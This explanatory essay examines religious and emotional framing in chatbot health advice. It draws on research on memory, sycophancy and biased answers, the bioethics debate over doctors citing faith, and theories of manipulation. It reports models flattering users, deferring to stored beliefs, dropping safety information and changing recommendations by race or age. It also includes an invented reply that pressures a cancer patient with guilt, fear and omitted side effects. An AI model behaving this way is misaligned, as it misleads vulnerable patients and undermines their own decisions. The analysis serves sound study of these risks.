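# Religious and emotional framing in chatbot health advice, and when personalisation steers the decision

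## How a chatbot fits a health answer to the person asking

A chatbot lets people converse with a language model, a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and writes replies, though some older health chatbots ran on scripted software instead. People bring chatbots their symptoms, test results and treatment choices, and the reply often depends on who seems to be asking. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) define personalisation as the process by which an AI system adapts its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about a user. In health, that information may include the user's age, diagnosis, faith or fears.

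Framing is the choice of wording, reasons and emphasis used to present a given set of facts. Religious framing presents a choice in terms of a faith's teachings, practices or shared identity. Emotional framing appeals to feeling, or fits the tone to the user's emotional state. Both can help a person decide for herself, but they can also steer her. Steering means moving her towards one option, whether or not anyone intends it and whether the option is good or bad. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about the exact test.

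More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) put healthcare at more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and 18% to get information on something they were uncomfortable talking about. A chatbot is most likely to be the only adviser when people are uncomfortable talking about the subject.

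Some of these conversations replace a medical visit. Among recent users Gallup surveyed, 14% had skipped an appointment in the previous 30 days because of what the AI told them. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice.

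### Why adapt the answer at all

The most obvious reason to fit a health answer to the person asking is to help them understand it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, put the number of Americans with limited health literacy at about 80 million, and an answer written for a physician is of little use to them. Another reason is trust. Only a third of the recent users in Gallup's survey trusted the AI health information they had received, and a reply that ignores much of what a person wrote is unlikely to gain the trust of the others.

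The right answer also depends on the patient's values. Whether a few more months of life are worth a hard course of treatment depends on what the patient wants the months for, and for many patients faith is part of that. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tested how often models bring up religion in answers to everyday ethical questions. It found that the more religious people were, the more references to religion they generally expected. The models mentioned religion more readily when answering abstract questions about existence than practical ones, such as how to cope with grief. A user who lives by her faith may find that a practical answer with no mention of religion doesn't suit her.

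### A product that uses personal health data

Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began offering to adult users in the United States in July 2026, gives the chatbot access to a wide range of personal health information. Users can connect Apple Health, its Android counterpart Health Connect, medical records from supported US hospital systems, and accounts with the providers One Medical and Function Health. They can also add or correct their current conditions, medications and family history. ChatGPT can then use this information in any conversation, for instance to compare a new lab result with earlier ones or to find a restaurant that suits an allergy. It can also send unprompted updates when new records arrive or a trend appears in the data.

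As of late November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* lists four permission settings, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The default is the third, "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI does not train its foundation models on the synced records or use them to target advertisements, but it may train on conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings. The help page describes the product as support for medical care, not a tool for diagnosis or treatment.

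Connected records are mostly clinical, so a user's faith or fears are more likely to appear in what they type. When memory is on, ChatGPT can create memories from conversations that use Health, but not directly from the synced data. These memories can shape later chats.

### How faith or feeling reaches the model

The simplest way for a chatbot to fit an answer to a user is to respond to what she says in the conversation. If she mentions her church or writes that she is terrified, that text affects the reply, along with the rest of her message. It can change the substance of the answer as well as the wording. *Calibrated?* (2026) added markers of religion and sexual orientation to medical exam questions about adult patients, tested nine models on them, and found distortions in both accuracy and confidence.

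A chatbot with memory can use a remark from an earlier conversation. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that such products usually keep a list of short statements about the user and insert it as text before each new conversation. A belief mentioned in March therefore becomes part of the background to a question asked in June. The product may save these statements without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT logs and stored memories, found that the product turned one-off health questions into lasting profile entries, including one about treatment for opioid addiction. However, a January 2026 screenshot in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows an OpenAI help page stating that the company had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted. The two accounts may describe different versions of the product.

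Pulipaka and colleagues also tested how stored beliefs affect answers. They gave 18 models questions that called for an objective reply, together with memories of the user's opinions or identity, and counted how often the reply wrongly deferred to the memory. The median model failed on 97.8% of the cases, and the average failure rate on the health cases was 88.9%. These figures do not estimate everyday frequency, because the researchers searched for the combinations most likely to cause failure and counted a case as failed if one reply in three attempts was bad. When they let through only memories that closely matched the question, the average rate of deference fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions where a memory would have helped rose from 20% to 97%. Such a filter may well exclude a user's wish to avoid blood products along with her mistaken belief about a drug.

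The operator, the company or clinic that offers the chatbot, can also shape its answers by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A hospital with a religious mission could use one to ask for replies in keeping with its teaching, and the patient would ordinarily not see it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, used a prompt that cast the model as the user's friend. Such instructions can also make a conversation less emotional. In a two-day pilot with 119 people who sought relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the model escalating the emotional content. They rewrote its instructions to prevent this, then ran further internal pilots to check that the change had worked.

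A model can also pick up clues that the user never meant to give. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots ahead of the same yes-or-no questions, then compared the answers across groups of users. The medical questions asked whether a symptom needed medical attention, and a doctor had confirmed that the right answer did not depend on who was asking. Two open models, Llama3 and Qwen3, still advised older people to see a doctor less often than younger ones. Religion was among the traits to which both models were particularly sensitive across the five subjects tested, which included medicine, law and salaries. These findings call for caution because the researchers chose the medical questions on which each model was least certain, where small influences are most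 likely to change the answer. Some users may also have stated their identity outright, since many of the conversations were about their values.

The way a patient talks can mislead a model even if the model makes no guess about who the patient is. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one marked by money worries and the other by family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve fairly small open models gave wrong answers to 36.5% of the clinical versions and 46.2% of the patients' versions. In one case, the clinical version recorded no hallucinations, and the patient's version said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the patient's version, most of the models chose a form of dementia that typically involves seeing such things. The patients'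 versions were more than twice as long and often added details, so voice alone may not explain the gap. Telling the models to ignore how the patient talked closed only 14% of the gap, but having the model first rewrite the account as a clinical note halved it.

### What training has already put in place

All of this acts on a model whose replies have already been shaped by training. After first training a model on text, developers commonly show people alternative replies, ask which they prefer, and train the model further to make the preferred kind more likely. People like to feel understood, but they also like to be told they are right, and a preference score does not separate the two. The result can be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the cost of accuracy. A pleasing answer could serve a frightened patient badly if they are leaning towards refusing treatment.

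Expert ratings can counteract this. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example replies. Their comments become rubrics for scoring health answers. A physician can mark down a reply that misses a warning sign, even if the patient would have liked it. The listed criteria include accuracy, completeness and appropriate caution, but not whether an appeal to the user's beliefs was fair.

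Developers also choose a persona, the character in which the model speaks. They may describe it in a system prompt or build it in by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on selected examples, in this case replies written in the persona's style. A fine-tuned persona affects every user, including those who have disclosed nothing about themselves, and training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate.

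### Tone, reasons, facts and recommendation

A chatbot can change four things in a reply to suit the user, some easier to notice than others. Tone is the most visible. In *OP-Bench*, replies written with access to memory used more deferential and agreeable language than replies without it. The chatbot can also change the reasons it offers. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* suggests that a model might mention religious resources as one possible path, or ask whether the user would like religious guidance.

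A change in the facts is harder to see because the user does not know what is missing. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this with a harmless-looking preference about answer style, stored in a chatbot's memory, and found that it removed safety information from replies to later, unrelated questions. The recommendation may also change. Liu and Liu cite a case in which an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, recommended surgery for White patients and conservative management for Black patients with otherwise identical clinical details.

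A chatbot can make any of these changes without using a religious word. *LUCid* (2026), a test of personalisation over long histories, uses a second language model, called a model judge, to score replies against a written rubric. The score is meant to depend on whether a reply's content suits the likely norms of someone of the user's religion, regardless of whether the reply names that religion. A reply could pass while leaving out, without saying so, an option that this particular user would have wanted to consider.

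An example, with an invented patient and invented numbers, makes the four easier to tell apart. A woman of 58 has had surgery for cancer. Of 100 patients like her, 70 are alive after ten years with surgery alone and 80 with surgery followed by chemotherapy. The chemotherapy puts 5 in 100 in hospital with a serious infection and leaves 10 in 100 with lasting numbness in the hands or feet. She tells a chatbot that she is frightened, that her body is a gift from God which she has a duty to look after, and that she is inclined to refuse the chemotherapy, and asks what she should do. A plain reply would give her all these figures, tell her that the treatment has both real benefits and harms, and advise her to talk to her oncologist before deciding.

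Reply A gives the same information more gently. It begins by acknowledging that the decision is frightening, uses short sentences, and presents the figures one at a time.

In Reply B, the chatbot refers to what she wrote: "You described your body as a gift you have a duty to look after. Some people who believe that accept chemotherapy as part of the looking after. Others think of the harm the drugs can do, and feel the same duty pulling the other way." It then gives every figure, asks which view is closer to hers, and suggests that she talk to her oncologist and, if she wishes, her pastor.

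Reply C reads: "Scripture calls your body a temple. Refuse this treatment and you let the temple fall, while your family watches. Chemotherapy cuts your risk of dying by a third. Call the hospital today and accept." It leaves out infection and numbness.

| | Tone | Reasons offered | Facts | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | Gentler | As in the plain reply | Complete | Talk to the oncologist, then decide |
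| Reply B | Slightly warmer | Adds her own stated belief, read both ways | Complete | The same, with her pastor as an option |
| Reply C | Alarming | Scripture she had not cited, guilt and fear | Side effects and survival without the drugs left out | Accept today |

The one statistic in Reply C is correct, since deaths fall by a third, from 30 in 100 to 20 in 100. That is ten fewer deaths per 100 people, so ten people must take the drugs for one more to be alive after ten years, and 70 of the 100 would have lived that long without them. Someone who checked the reply only for false medical statements would find none.

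Reply B is harder to judge because the model chose which two readings of her belief to offer and which to put first, and a patient in distress may give more weight to the first. If it had offered only the reading that favours chemotherapy, it could have steered her without changing any of the facts.

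## A doctor who appeals to a patient's faith: the ethical dispute

Ethicists have argued for years about whether a human doctor may do what the chatbot does in Replies B and C. In one much-discussed hypothetical case, Mr Kamala, a devout 51-year-old Hindu who has smoked a pack a day for 20 years, complains of chest pain, and his doctor sends him to an oncologist, Dr Chatterjee. She tells him about a promising new treatment for lung cancer, then adds that he should take it because Lord Shiva urges us to purify our bodies.

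Greenblum and Hubbard (2019), in *Responding to religious patients*, expect most people to be taken aback by that last remark. They argue that doctors should not cite religious considerations when helping a patient, or someone deciding for the patient, make a medical decision. They apply this to nurses and clinical ethicists too, but not to chaplains. Doctors may still pray with a patient, since a prayer is not usually a reason for or against a treatment. They may also ask what a patient means by religious language, because a family that says a miracle is coming may be expressing hope, or anger at the medical team.

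This puts Greenblum and Hubbard at odds with much of the earlier literature, which encourages doctors to answer religious reasons with religious reasons. Some ethicists suggest telling parents who are waiting for a miracle that God could still heal their child after treatment stops. Others suggest reinterpreting a belief, such as by telling a Christian family that suffering loses its meaning once there is no hope of recovery. A third approach is to offer a competing religious reason, such as telling a Muslim father who wants his daughter kept on life support that God expects people to use their bodies and resources wisely. In all the examples that Greenblum and Hubbard quote, the religious argument supports what the medical team would probably recommend anyway.

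### The Public Reason Argument

The first of Greenblum and Hubbard's two arguments borrows the idea of a public reason from the political philosopher John Rawls. A public reason is one that any reasonable person could recognise as counting in favour of something, whatever their religion or ethical outlook. Suppose Christian lawmakers defend a limit on car emissions by saying that the Bible forbids polluting the land. Non-Christians have no reason to accept that justification. Greenblum and Hubbard think the lawmakers also wrong their fellow Christians, because officials in a society of many faiths owe every citizen a public reason, such as the effect of clean air on health.

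Colgrove (2019), in *Responding (appropriately) to religious patients*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Public employees, such as lawmakers, should cite only public reasons in their professional capacity.
2. Doctors are like public employees in the relevant way.
3. Therefore doctors should cite only public reasons in their professional capacity.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Greenblum and Hubbard support with three facts about American medicine. Doctors accept government money through the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Their decisions affect how much of a scarce resource is left for others, as when one patient's life support keeps another from having it. State medical boards also regulate them. Greenblum and Hubbard try to add support from intuition with the Chatterjee case. In their view, her remark jars because a doctor at work occupies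 a public position, much like an instructor at a public college, who should not base academic advice on his own religion. Greenblum and Hubbard apply the rule even to doctors in Catholic hospitals.

Public reasons include shared moral ideas as well as scientific ones, and Greenblum and Hubbard think that most religious patients can translate their reasons into such terms. "The sanctity of life", for example, becomes "the intrinsic value of life". If a patient cannot or will not translate, they think a chaplain should talk to him and then explain his view to the doctor in non-religious language. In a blog post, *Physicians as public servants* (2019), they present this as a consequence of liberalism, which aims at a public sphere with room for every reasonable view of the good life.

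### The Fiduciary Argument

Greenblum and Hubbard's other argument is based on the doctor's role as a fiduciary, someone entrusted with power over another person's interests, as a lawyer is by a client. It does not depend on doctors being like officials. They argue that patients entrust doctors with this power on the understanding, among others, that doctors will rely on considerations consistent with current medical science. Religious considerations such as miracles are not among these. A doctor who cites them therefore breaks the understanding, as she would by consulting the patient's horoscope, and weakens the trust on which the relationship depends. The claim about weakened trust is empirical, and Greenblum and Hubbard concede in a footnote that they found no studies to support it.

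In a second invented case, Ms Stevens has spent ten days on a breathing tube in intensive care, and Dr Thompson wants to perform a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe that would replace the tube in her mouth. Ms Stevens and her husband are Evangelical Christians. He believes in miracles and wants the doctor to "do everything", but he is torn about the operation. Dr Thompson, who is also a Christian, senses that he is leaning towards refusal. She tells him that God's choices do not depend on individual prayers and that he should put his faith in God's love.

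Greenblum and Hubbard think Dr Thompson's fault is that she breached a doctor's role, though some readers will think it is manipulation. Even if she did manipulate her patient, they would still see the breach as the wrong. But they argue that offering a reason is not manipulative just because the doctor knows it will persuade, and they assume that she sincerely believes the reason is relevant. This defence is hard to extend to a chatbot. Dr Thompson shares the faith she appeals to, whereas a chatbot has no religion and can produce the same sentence for a Christian, a Hindu or an atheist on request.

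The duty to avoid religious reasons is also *pro tanto*, meaning that stronger considerations can outweigh it. A doctor might be justified in discussing religion if silence would cause the patient lethal stress, or if the patient can think only in religious terms, no chaplain is available, and the decision cannot wait. People using a chatbot at home almost never have a chaplain at hand, but most have time to find one, or to talk to their own pastor or imam, before they decide.

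### What the critics answered

Colgrove accepts that lawmakers should give public reasons but argues that doctors need not. A law binds a whole population with many outlooks, so its justification should make sense to all of them, whereas a patient's treatment binds nobody else. The doctor therefore needs only reasons that this patient can accept or at least understand, and these may include religious reasons the patient has brought up.

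Colgrove also changes the Chatterjee case so that Mr Kamala has already said his faith gives him a reason to look after his body. Dr Chatterjee describes the treatment and remarks that, since he sees his faith as favouring treatment, he has all the more reason to accept it. Colgrove expects most readers to find this much less jarring. If so, the original remark may have jarred for an ordinary social reason: she brought up a stranger's religion out of nowhere and assumed that it mattered to his decision. The college instructor example does not support Greenblum and Hubbard's argument either, because the instructor gives advice based on his own religion. Colgrove grants that they may have shown why doctors should keep their own faith out of the discussion, but they have not shown that a doctor must ignore the patient's.

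In reply, Hubbard and Greenblum, in *Physicians’ duty to refrain from religious discourse*, deny that public reason applies only to decisions that bind a diverse group. They say that the three facts about funding, allocation and regulation are together enough for it to apply. These facts explain why doctors owe the public an account of how they use public money and scarce equipment, but not why that duty would cover a conversation about what one woman's beliefs mean for her own body. Their reply is stronger when the conversation affects how those resources are used. If continuing one patient's life support takes the last intensive care bed, the decision affects somebody else, who could fairly ask for a reason that does not depend on the first patient's religion.

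Other critics attacked the idea of public reason itself. Dunn's editorial on the exchange, *Whither religion in medicine?* (2019), reports Griffin's objection that the concept is so empty that the medical profession can fill it with its own values and present them as neutral. Greenblum and Hubbard (2019), in *Public Reason and Physicians’ Duty to Refrain from Religious Discourse*, reply that dividing labour between doctors and chaplains is hardly oppression, that chaplains can bring marginalised patients into the conversation, and that reasonableness, properly understood, can be used against the powerful. This answers the accusation of oppression better than it answers Griffin's point about neutrality. A doctor who says "we want the best chance of survival", for example, has ranked survival above other goods without sounding religious or partisan.

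In *Remaining ambiguities surrounding theological negotiation and spiritual care* (2019), the clinical ethicist Trevor Bibler asks what exactly the "theological negotiation" that Greenblum and Hubbard forbid is, and why chaplains should be the only healthcare workers allowed to engage in it. He observes that Dr Chatterjee and Dr Thompson add a "theological veneer" to recommendations they have already argued for, which is different from arguing with a family about what God wants. The distinction matters for chatbots because a model can easily add a verse to a standard answer. The verse gives the patient no new information, and its most likely effect is to make the recommendation more attractive.

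In *Doing theology in medical decision-making*, Eberly and Frush argue that doctors should engage with patients' religious and spiritual concerns. They cite research in which most patients wanted this but most never received it, even near the end of life. They think all doctors "do theology" in some sense and should learn to do it well. They also reject the Fiduciary Argument's account of trust as too narrow. In Dunn's summary, they hold that sick people entrust a doctor with a core part of themselves as well as the facts of their disease. Dunn finds this persuasive, but he doesn't think it entitles doctors to raise religion before the patient does.

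Frush, Eberly and their colleague Farr Curlin have described how such a conversation might go. Their patient is a 47-year-old man with a history of alcohol abuse who refuses pain relief after surgery because he believes God wants him to atone for his sins. Smith reports in *Some patients believe God wants them to suffer. How to respond* that they advise the doctor to work out first whether the refusal threatens the man's health, then to ask how his beliefs affect the decision. The doctor may respectfully challenge the refusal and suggest inviting members of the man's faith community, even though they might strengthen his resolve. A chaplain should be free to explore other understandings of suffering within the man's tradition, without working towards an outcome the medical team has already chosen. A doctor who finally says no should explain why. This advice permits persuasion, but the patient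 can see who is trying to persuade him and on what grounds.

These objections make the blanket ban hard to defend. Colgrove's revised case shows that a doctor can mention a patient's own belief without imposing anything on him. No studies support the claim that doing so damages trust, and the evidence that many patients want such conversations counts against it. The objections do not defeat a narrower rule that a doctor should not introduce religious reasons the patient has not raised, or use her position to promote her own faith. There is also a serious worry about competence, which Dunn attributes to two of the commentators, Schuklenk and Gill. It applies even when the doctor has the patient's permission, because few oncologists have the training to say what a Hindu or an Evangelical should conclude about chemotherapy.

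These arguments carry different weight for chatbots. A general chatbot run by a private company holds no medical licence and allocates no hospital beds, so the Public Reason Argument barely applies to it, although it would apply more strongly to one that a public hospital offered its patients. The Fiduciary Argument depends on what users expect, and the more religious people are, the more they generally expect models to mention religion. As for competence, a model's training text probably contains more theology than most oncologists have read, but the model can still misjudge which strand of a tradition a user belongs to, and no congregation or medical board will hold it accountable.

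### What makes an influence manipulative

None of this settles whether Dr Thompson, or a chatbot in her place, manipulates the listener. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) describes problems with all the leading ones.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives a counterexample to the common proposal that manipulation bypasses reason. A pure case of bypassing reason would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such messages worked as well as many people believe. In Gorin's example, a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God's existence quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. He plausibly manipulates them, but his plan works only because they can reason. They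 take the quotations as a sign that he is like them, and given their values this looks like a good reason to vote for him.

One could relax the definition and say that manipulation *subverts* reason, or stops it from working as it should. Gorin describes a doctor whose patient, a woman of 90 with perhaps six months to live, insists on an expensive treatment that he considers futile. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she refuses it. Both statements are true, but the wording has led her to a choice that conflicts with her firm wish for every possible treatment. This case fits the relaxed definition well. However, a doctor might use the same trick to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that accords with her considered judgement. The framing would then help her reason work as it should. Gorin concludes that a person can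 manipulate someone even by offering only good reasons and sound arguments.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, propose another definition of manipulation, as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. Persuasion appeals openly to that power and coercion removes acceptable options, whereas a manipulator exploits weaknesses in thought or feeling without the target's awareness. Manipulation need not involve a false belief. They had in mind digital platforms, which can learn about a person's emotional state and vulnerabilities from her data and adjust what she sees accordingly. A chatbot with a memory of her fears and beliefs fits this description closely.

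But much manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. People who are guilt-tripped often know exactly what the other person wants from them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but the guilt trip may still work.

In an account first published in 1996, Robert Noggle argues that beliefs, desires and emotions can each fall short of their own ideals. A belief does so if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and a person's attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. Noggle defines manipulating someone as trying to make her fall short of these ideals. His definition explains why exaggeration, misplaced guilt and distraction all seem to be tools of manipulation. It does not require the manipulator to act in secret.

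Open pressure is a problem for the view that manipulation works by giving someone faulty beliefs or desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the ethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King, in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient does not take a drug. The patient remains unconvinced that he needs it but agrees, to stay on good terms with the doctor. He may be right that the doctor would be upset, and his wish for a good relationship need not be faulty. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to cover such cases by treating manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can include acting against one's own better judgement. Whether all manipulative pressure works that way is still disputed.

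Another difficulty is whose standards determine whether a belief or feeling is faulty. Noggle's original version uses the manipulator's own standards, so someone who spreads a groundless fear that he shares is not manipulating anyone. This is hard to apply to a chatbot, because it is unclear what a model's own view of a user's fear would be. Michael Klenk avoids the problem by defining a manipulator as someone who uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals real reasons to the target. A developer could meet that definition without intending to mislead any patient, if they trained a model to produce whatever users rate highly and never checked whether its emotional appeals had any basis in the medical facts.

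#### When an appeal to feeling is fair

Only a very broad version of the first account, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, makes every appeal to emotion manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that version because graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, and even dressing up for a job interview, would count as manipulative. Noggle's account suggests a better test, which is whether the emotion suits the facts. A man with crushing chest pain who plans to sleep it off ought to be frightened, and a doctor who frightens him into calling an ambulance has helped him understand his situation. The same tone would be wrong for a mild cold. Soothing a patient can also fail the test if the danger is real and the patient stops paying attention to it.

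The test is harder to apply when the facts are mixed. Some fear is clearly appropriate for the woman deciding about chemotherapy, but there is no standard measure of how much, and she may reasonably fear permanent numbness too. The test is even harder to apply to guilt, which would suit the facts only if refusing treatment were wrong. Whether it is wrong for her depends on the religious and moral question she is trying to answer.

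Many philosophers hold that manipulating someone for their own benefit can still be wrong to some degree, which is why people object to it in medicine even when the treatment works. Every doctor has to frame the figures somehow, but that does not justify every way of framing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who cannot avoid bumping into people, but who also uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door, which he could have avoided.

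### Four models of the doctor, and a chatbot that can adopt any of them

In 1992, Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel used four models of the doctor-patient relationship to address how far a doctor may go in shaping a patient's decision. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe these models in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* The *paternalistic* doctor acts on her own judgement of what is best for the patient, overriding his preferences. The *informative* doctor supplies the relevant facts and leaves the choice to him. The *interpretive* doctor supplies the facts and also helps him work out what he values and which option suits those values. The *deliberative* doctor acts as a friend or teacher. She discusses which health-related values are worth having and may try to persuade him, without coercion, to take the course she thinks best.

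In a footnote, Greenblum and Hubbard say their view of trust is consistent with the deliberative model, which the Emanuels preferred. The combination is odd because it allows the doctor to argue that the patient should care more about living longer, but not to mention the belief his current priorities are based on.

Human doctors rarely have the time or skill to switch between these roles on request. Zohny and colleagues propose that a chatbot could do so, and that patients' autonomy gives them a reason to want the choice. As a demonstration, they had GPT-4, a model now several generations old, write four dialogues about one patient from the Emanuels' paper, a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5-centimetre breast tumour that responds to hormones. The paternalistic doctor recommended removing the whole breast and warned against delay. The deliberative doctor asked about the patient's priorities and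 settled on removing only the tumour, followed by radiation. GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines, so the dialogues show that the model could imitate each style but not how real patients would respond. Still, the two styles led to different operations for the same tumour, and a patient who picked a style of conversation might not realise that she was also making one recommendation more likely.

Zohny and colleagues extend their proposal to faith, imagining a chatbot that leads a patient through reflection on the meaning of her life, drawing on spiritual traditions she chooses. They see two main dangers in letting patients choose the chatbot's style. First, people may pick the style that confirms what they already think, so that someone with a serious misunderstanding chooses the informative style and is never challenged. Second, nobody knows whether a model told to persuade would give only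 good reasons or would start selecting facts to suit its recommendation. One safeguard they suggest is a second model that checks whether the first has slipped from persuasion into manipulation.

Steering can occur even in the interpretive role, which sounds the most respectful of the four to a patient with firm beliefs. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) broadly favour using models to help patients give consent. They build on *Scaffolding informed consent* (Wilkinson and Levy, 2024), which argues that people always depend on others to understand a complicated choice. Allen and colleagues propose that a patient first discuss her goals with a doctor and then talk to a consent application in her own time. The doctor reads a report of that conversation, clears up anything still unclear and confirms her consent.

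They warn that a model may subtly steer a patient towards a particular ranking of her values while helping her clarify them, or resolve an uncertainty too early. The order and wording of its questions can imply how much quality of life a longer life is worth. Suppose a chatbot asks the woman with cancer how important it is to her to see her grandchildren grow up, and raises the numbness in her hands only after she has answered. Each question is fair on its own, but by the end she may have decided that longevity is her first priority, and may believe she thought so all along.

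Allen and colleagues connect this with what they call "formative autonomy". People do not always come to a decision with settled preferences. They often form their values by choosing, and a model that summarises those values for them can take that work away. The woman believes she has a duty to look after her body, but she has not yet decided whether that duty counts for or against chemotherapy. Allen and colleagues suggest that a model should leave her room to decide by offering several ways of weighing the competing values and asking patients to put their own reasoning into words.

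Finding out whether a model steers patients' decisions is difficult. Comparing the choices of patients who used it with those of patients who did not would prove little, as Allen and colleagues point out, because good support ought to change some decisions. They propose looking at the quality of the decision instead, including whether it matches values the patient expressed earlier, whether she sticks to it on reflection, and whether she can explain it in terms of her own priorities. The last two measures would miss successful steering, because a patient who has absorbed a model's ranking of values will probably explain her choice fluently and stand by it. Her earlier values are a better check, provided someone records them before the chatbot conversation begins, though they cannot be decisive if she was still forming them.

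Models have one advantage over doctors here, because researchers can put the same question to a model many times, change one detail, and examine the order, emphasis and wording of the replies. Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, are more worried about the effect on patients, since a confident tone and an orderly, apparently complete answer can make framing effects stronger. They want health systems to tell patients when AI is shaping the information they receive for consent, and to name in advance who is responsible if the framing contributes to a poor decision.

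### The three chemotherapy replies under each account

Most people would call only Reply C manipulative, because it plays on guilt and fear and leaves out the side effects. The accounts that support this judgement do so for different reasons, and some accounts do not support it.

| Account of manipulation | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | No | No | No, since it gives her premises to reason from |
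| Any non-rational influence | Yes, through its tone | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Only if the tone exploits a weakness | Possibly, in the choice and order of readings | Yes for the missing facts, no for the guilt |
| Falling short of ideals | No, unless it calms her too much | No, if both readings are fair | Yes |
| Carelessness about reasons | Depends on why the developer chose the tone | Depends on whether anyone checked the readings | Almost certainly |

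The strict form of the first account does not cover Reply C, for the same reason that it does not cover the sceptical candidate. The verse about the temple works only if the woman connects it with her belief and draws a conclusion. The hidden influence account covers the reply's omissions, because she has no way of noticing that infection and numbness are missing. Noggle's account covers more of the reply, which gives her a misleading impression of the benefit, makes her feel fear and guilt out of proportion to the facts, and draws her attention to her family watching her when it should be on the choice.

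The accounts differ more once the missing facts are restored. A Reply C might give every figure and then say the same things about the temple and the family. It would hide nothing, so it would be hard to fault on the hidden influence account, and a deliberative doctor might even defend it as honest persuasion. On Noggle's account, whether it is manipulative depends on whether guilt is an appropriate response to refusing chemotherapy. That is what the woman asked, and a reply that assumes the guilt is appropriate decides the question for her.

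The hidden influence account is most relevant to Reply B, because the woman cannot see how the chatbot chose and ordered its two readings of her belief. Someone from her church might have told her that the duty to look after the body leaves her entirely free to decide in a case like this. If the order came from chance, calling it manipulation seems too strong. If a developer had found that people usually accept the first reading and arranged the replies accordingly, the case would be like the crowded train. The transcript would be identical either way, so a reader could not tell which had happened.

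Greenblum and Hubbard would fault a doctor who gave Reply B for discussing the patient's belief as a reason instead of leaving the subject to the chaplain or pastor. Colgrove would not object, since she raised her faith herself. Reply C does worse even by his standard, because it brings in a text she had not cited and tells her what it requires. If the chatbot dropped the Scripture but still told her that her family will have to watch, that the drugs cut her risk of dying by a third, and that she should call today, its appeal to family and survival would meet the test of public reason. A rule against religious content would not prohibit the pressure or the omission of side effects, though a doctor's duty to act in the patient's interest would still rule out the omission.

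Anne Barnhill, a philosopher whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks that for many practical purposes people need not agree on a definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. Reply C omits the harms, gives the relative figure without the absolute one, brings in a religious demand the patient had not mentioned, uses guilt, and pushes the patient to decide the same day. A researcher can check a chatbot's answers for each of these features without first defining manipulation, but European law on manipulative AI needs its own definition.

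## A Christian scientist's vaccine endorsement: what religious framing changes

In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, Chu, Pink and Willer (2021) showed unvaccinated American Christians an endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines from Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health. Those who also learned that Collins was a Christian trusted him noticeably more and were very slightly more willing to get the vaccine. This result points against Greenblum and Hubbard's claim that a doctor who brings in religion weakens patients' trust.

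### The Collins experiment

Chu and colleagues recruited 1,765 people online in May and June 2021. All identified as Christian, had not received any dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and rated their religiousness at 4 or higher on a seven-point scale. The researchers first asked how likely each person was to get vaccinated, and used the answers to make the two groups comparable. They registered the main analysis in advance.

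The control group read a biography of Collins, watched a video in which he answered questions about the vaccines' safety and efficacy, and read a short essay about medical experts' endorsement of vaccination. The other group received the same material with three additions. The biography identified Collins as a Christian, he began the video by declaring his "trust in Jesus as the source of all truth", and the essay included statistics showing that many medical experts are people of faith. These additions told participants about the experts' faith but gave no religious argument for the vaccine. The experiment therefore tests the effect of shared identity, not of religious reasons like those in Replies B and C to the woman considering chemotherapy.

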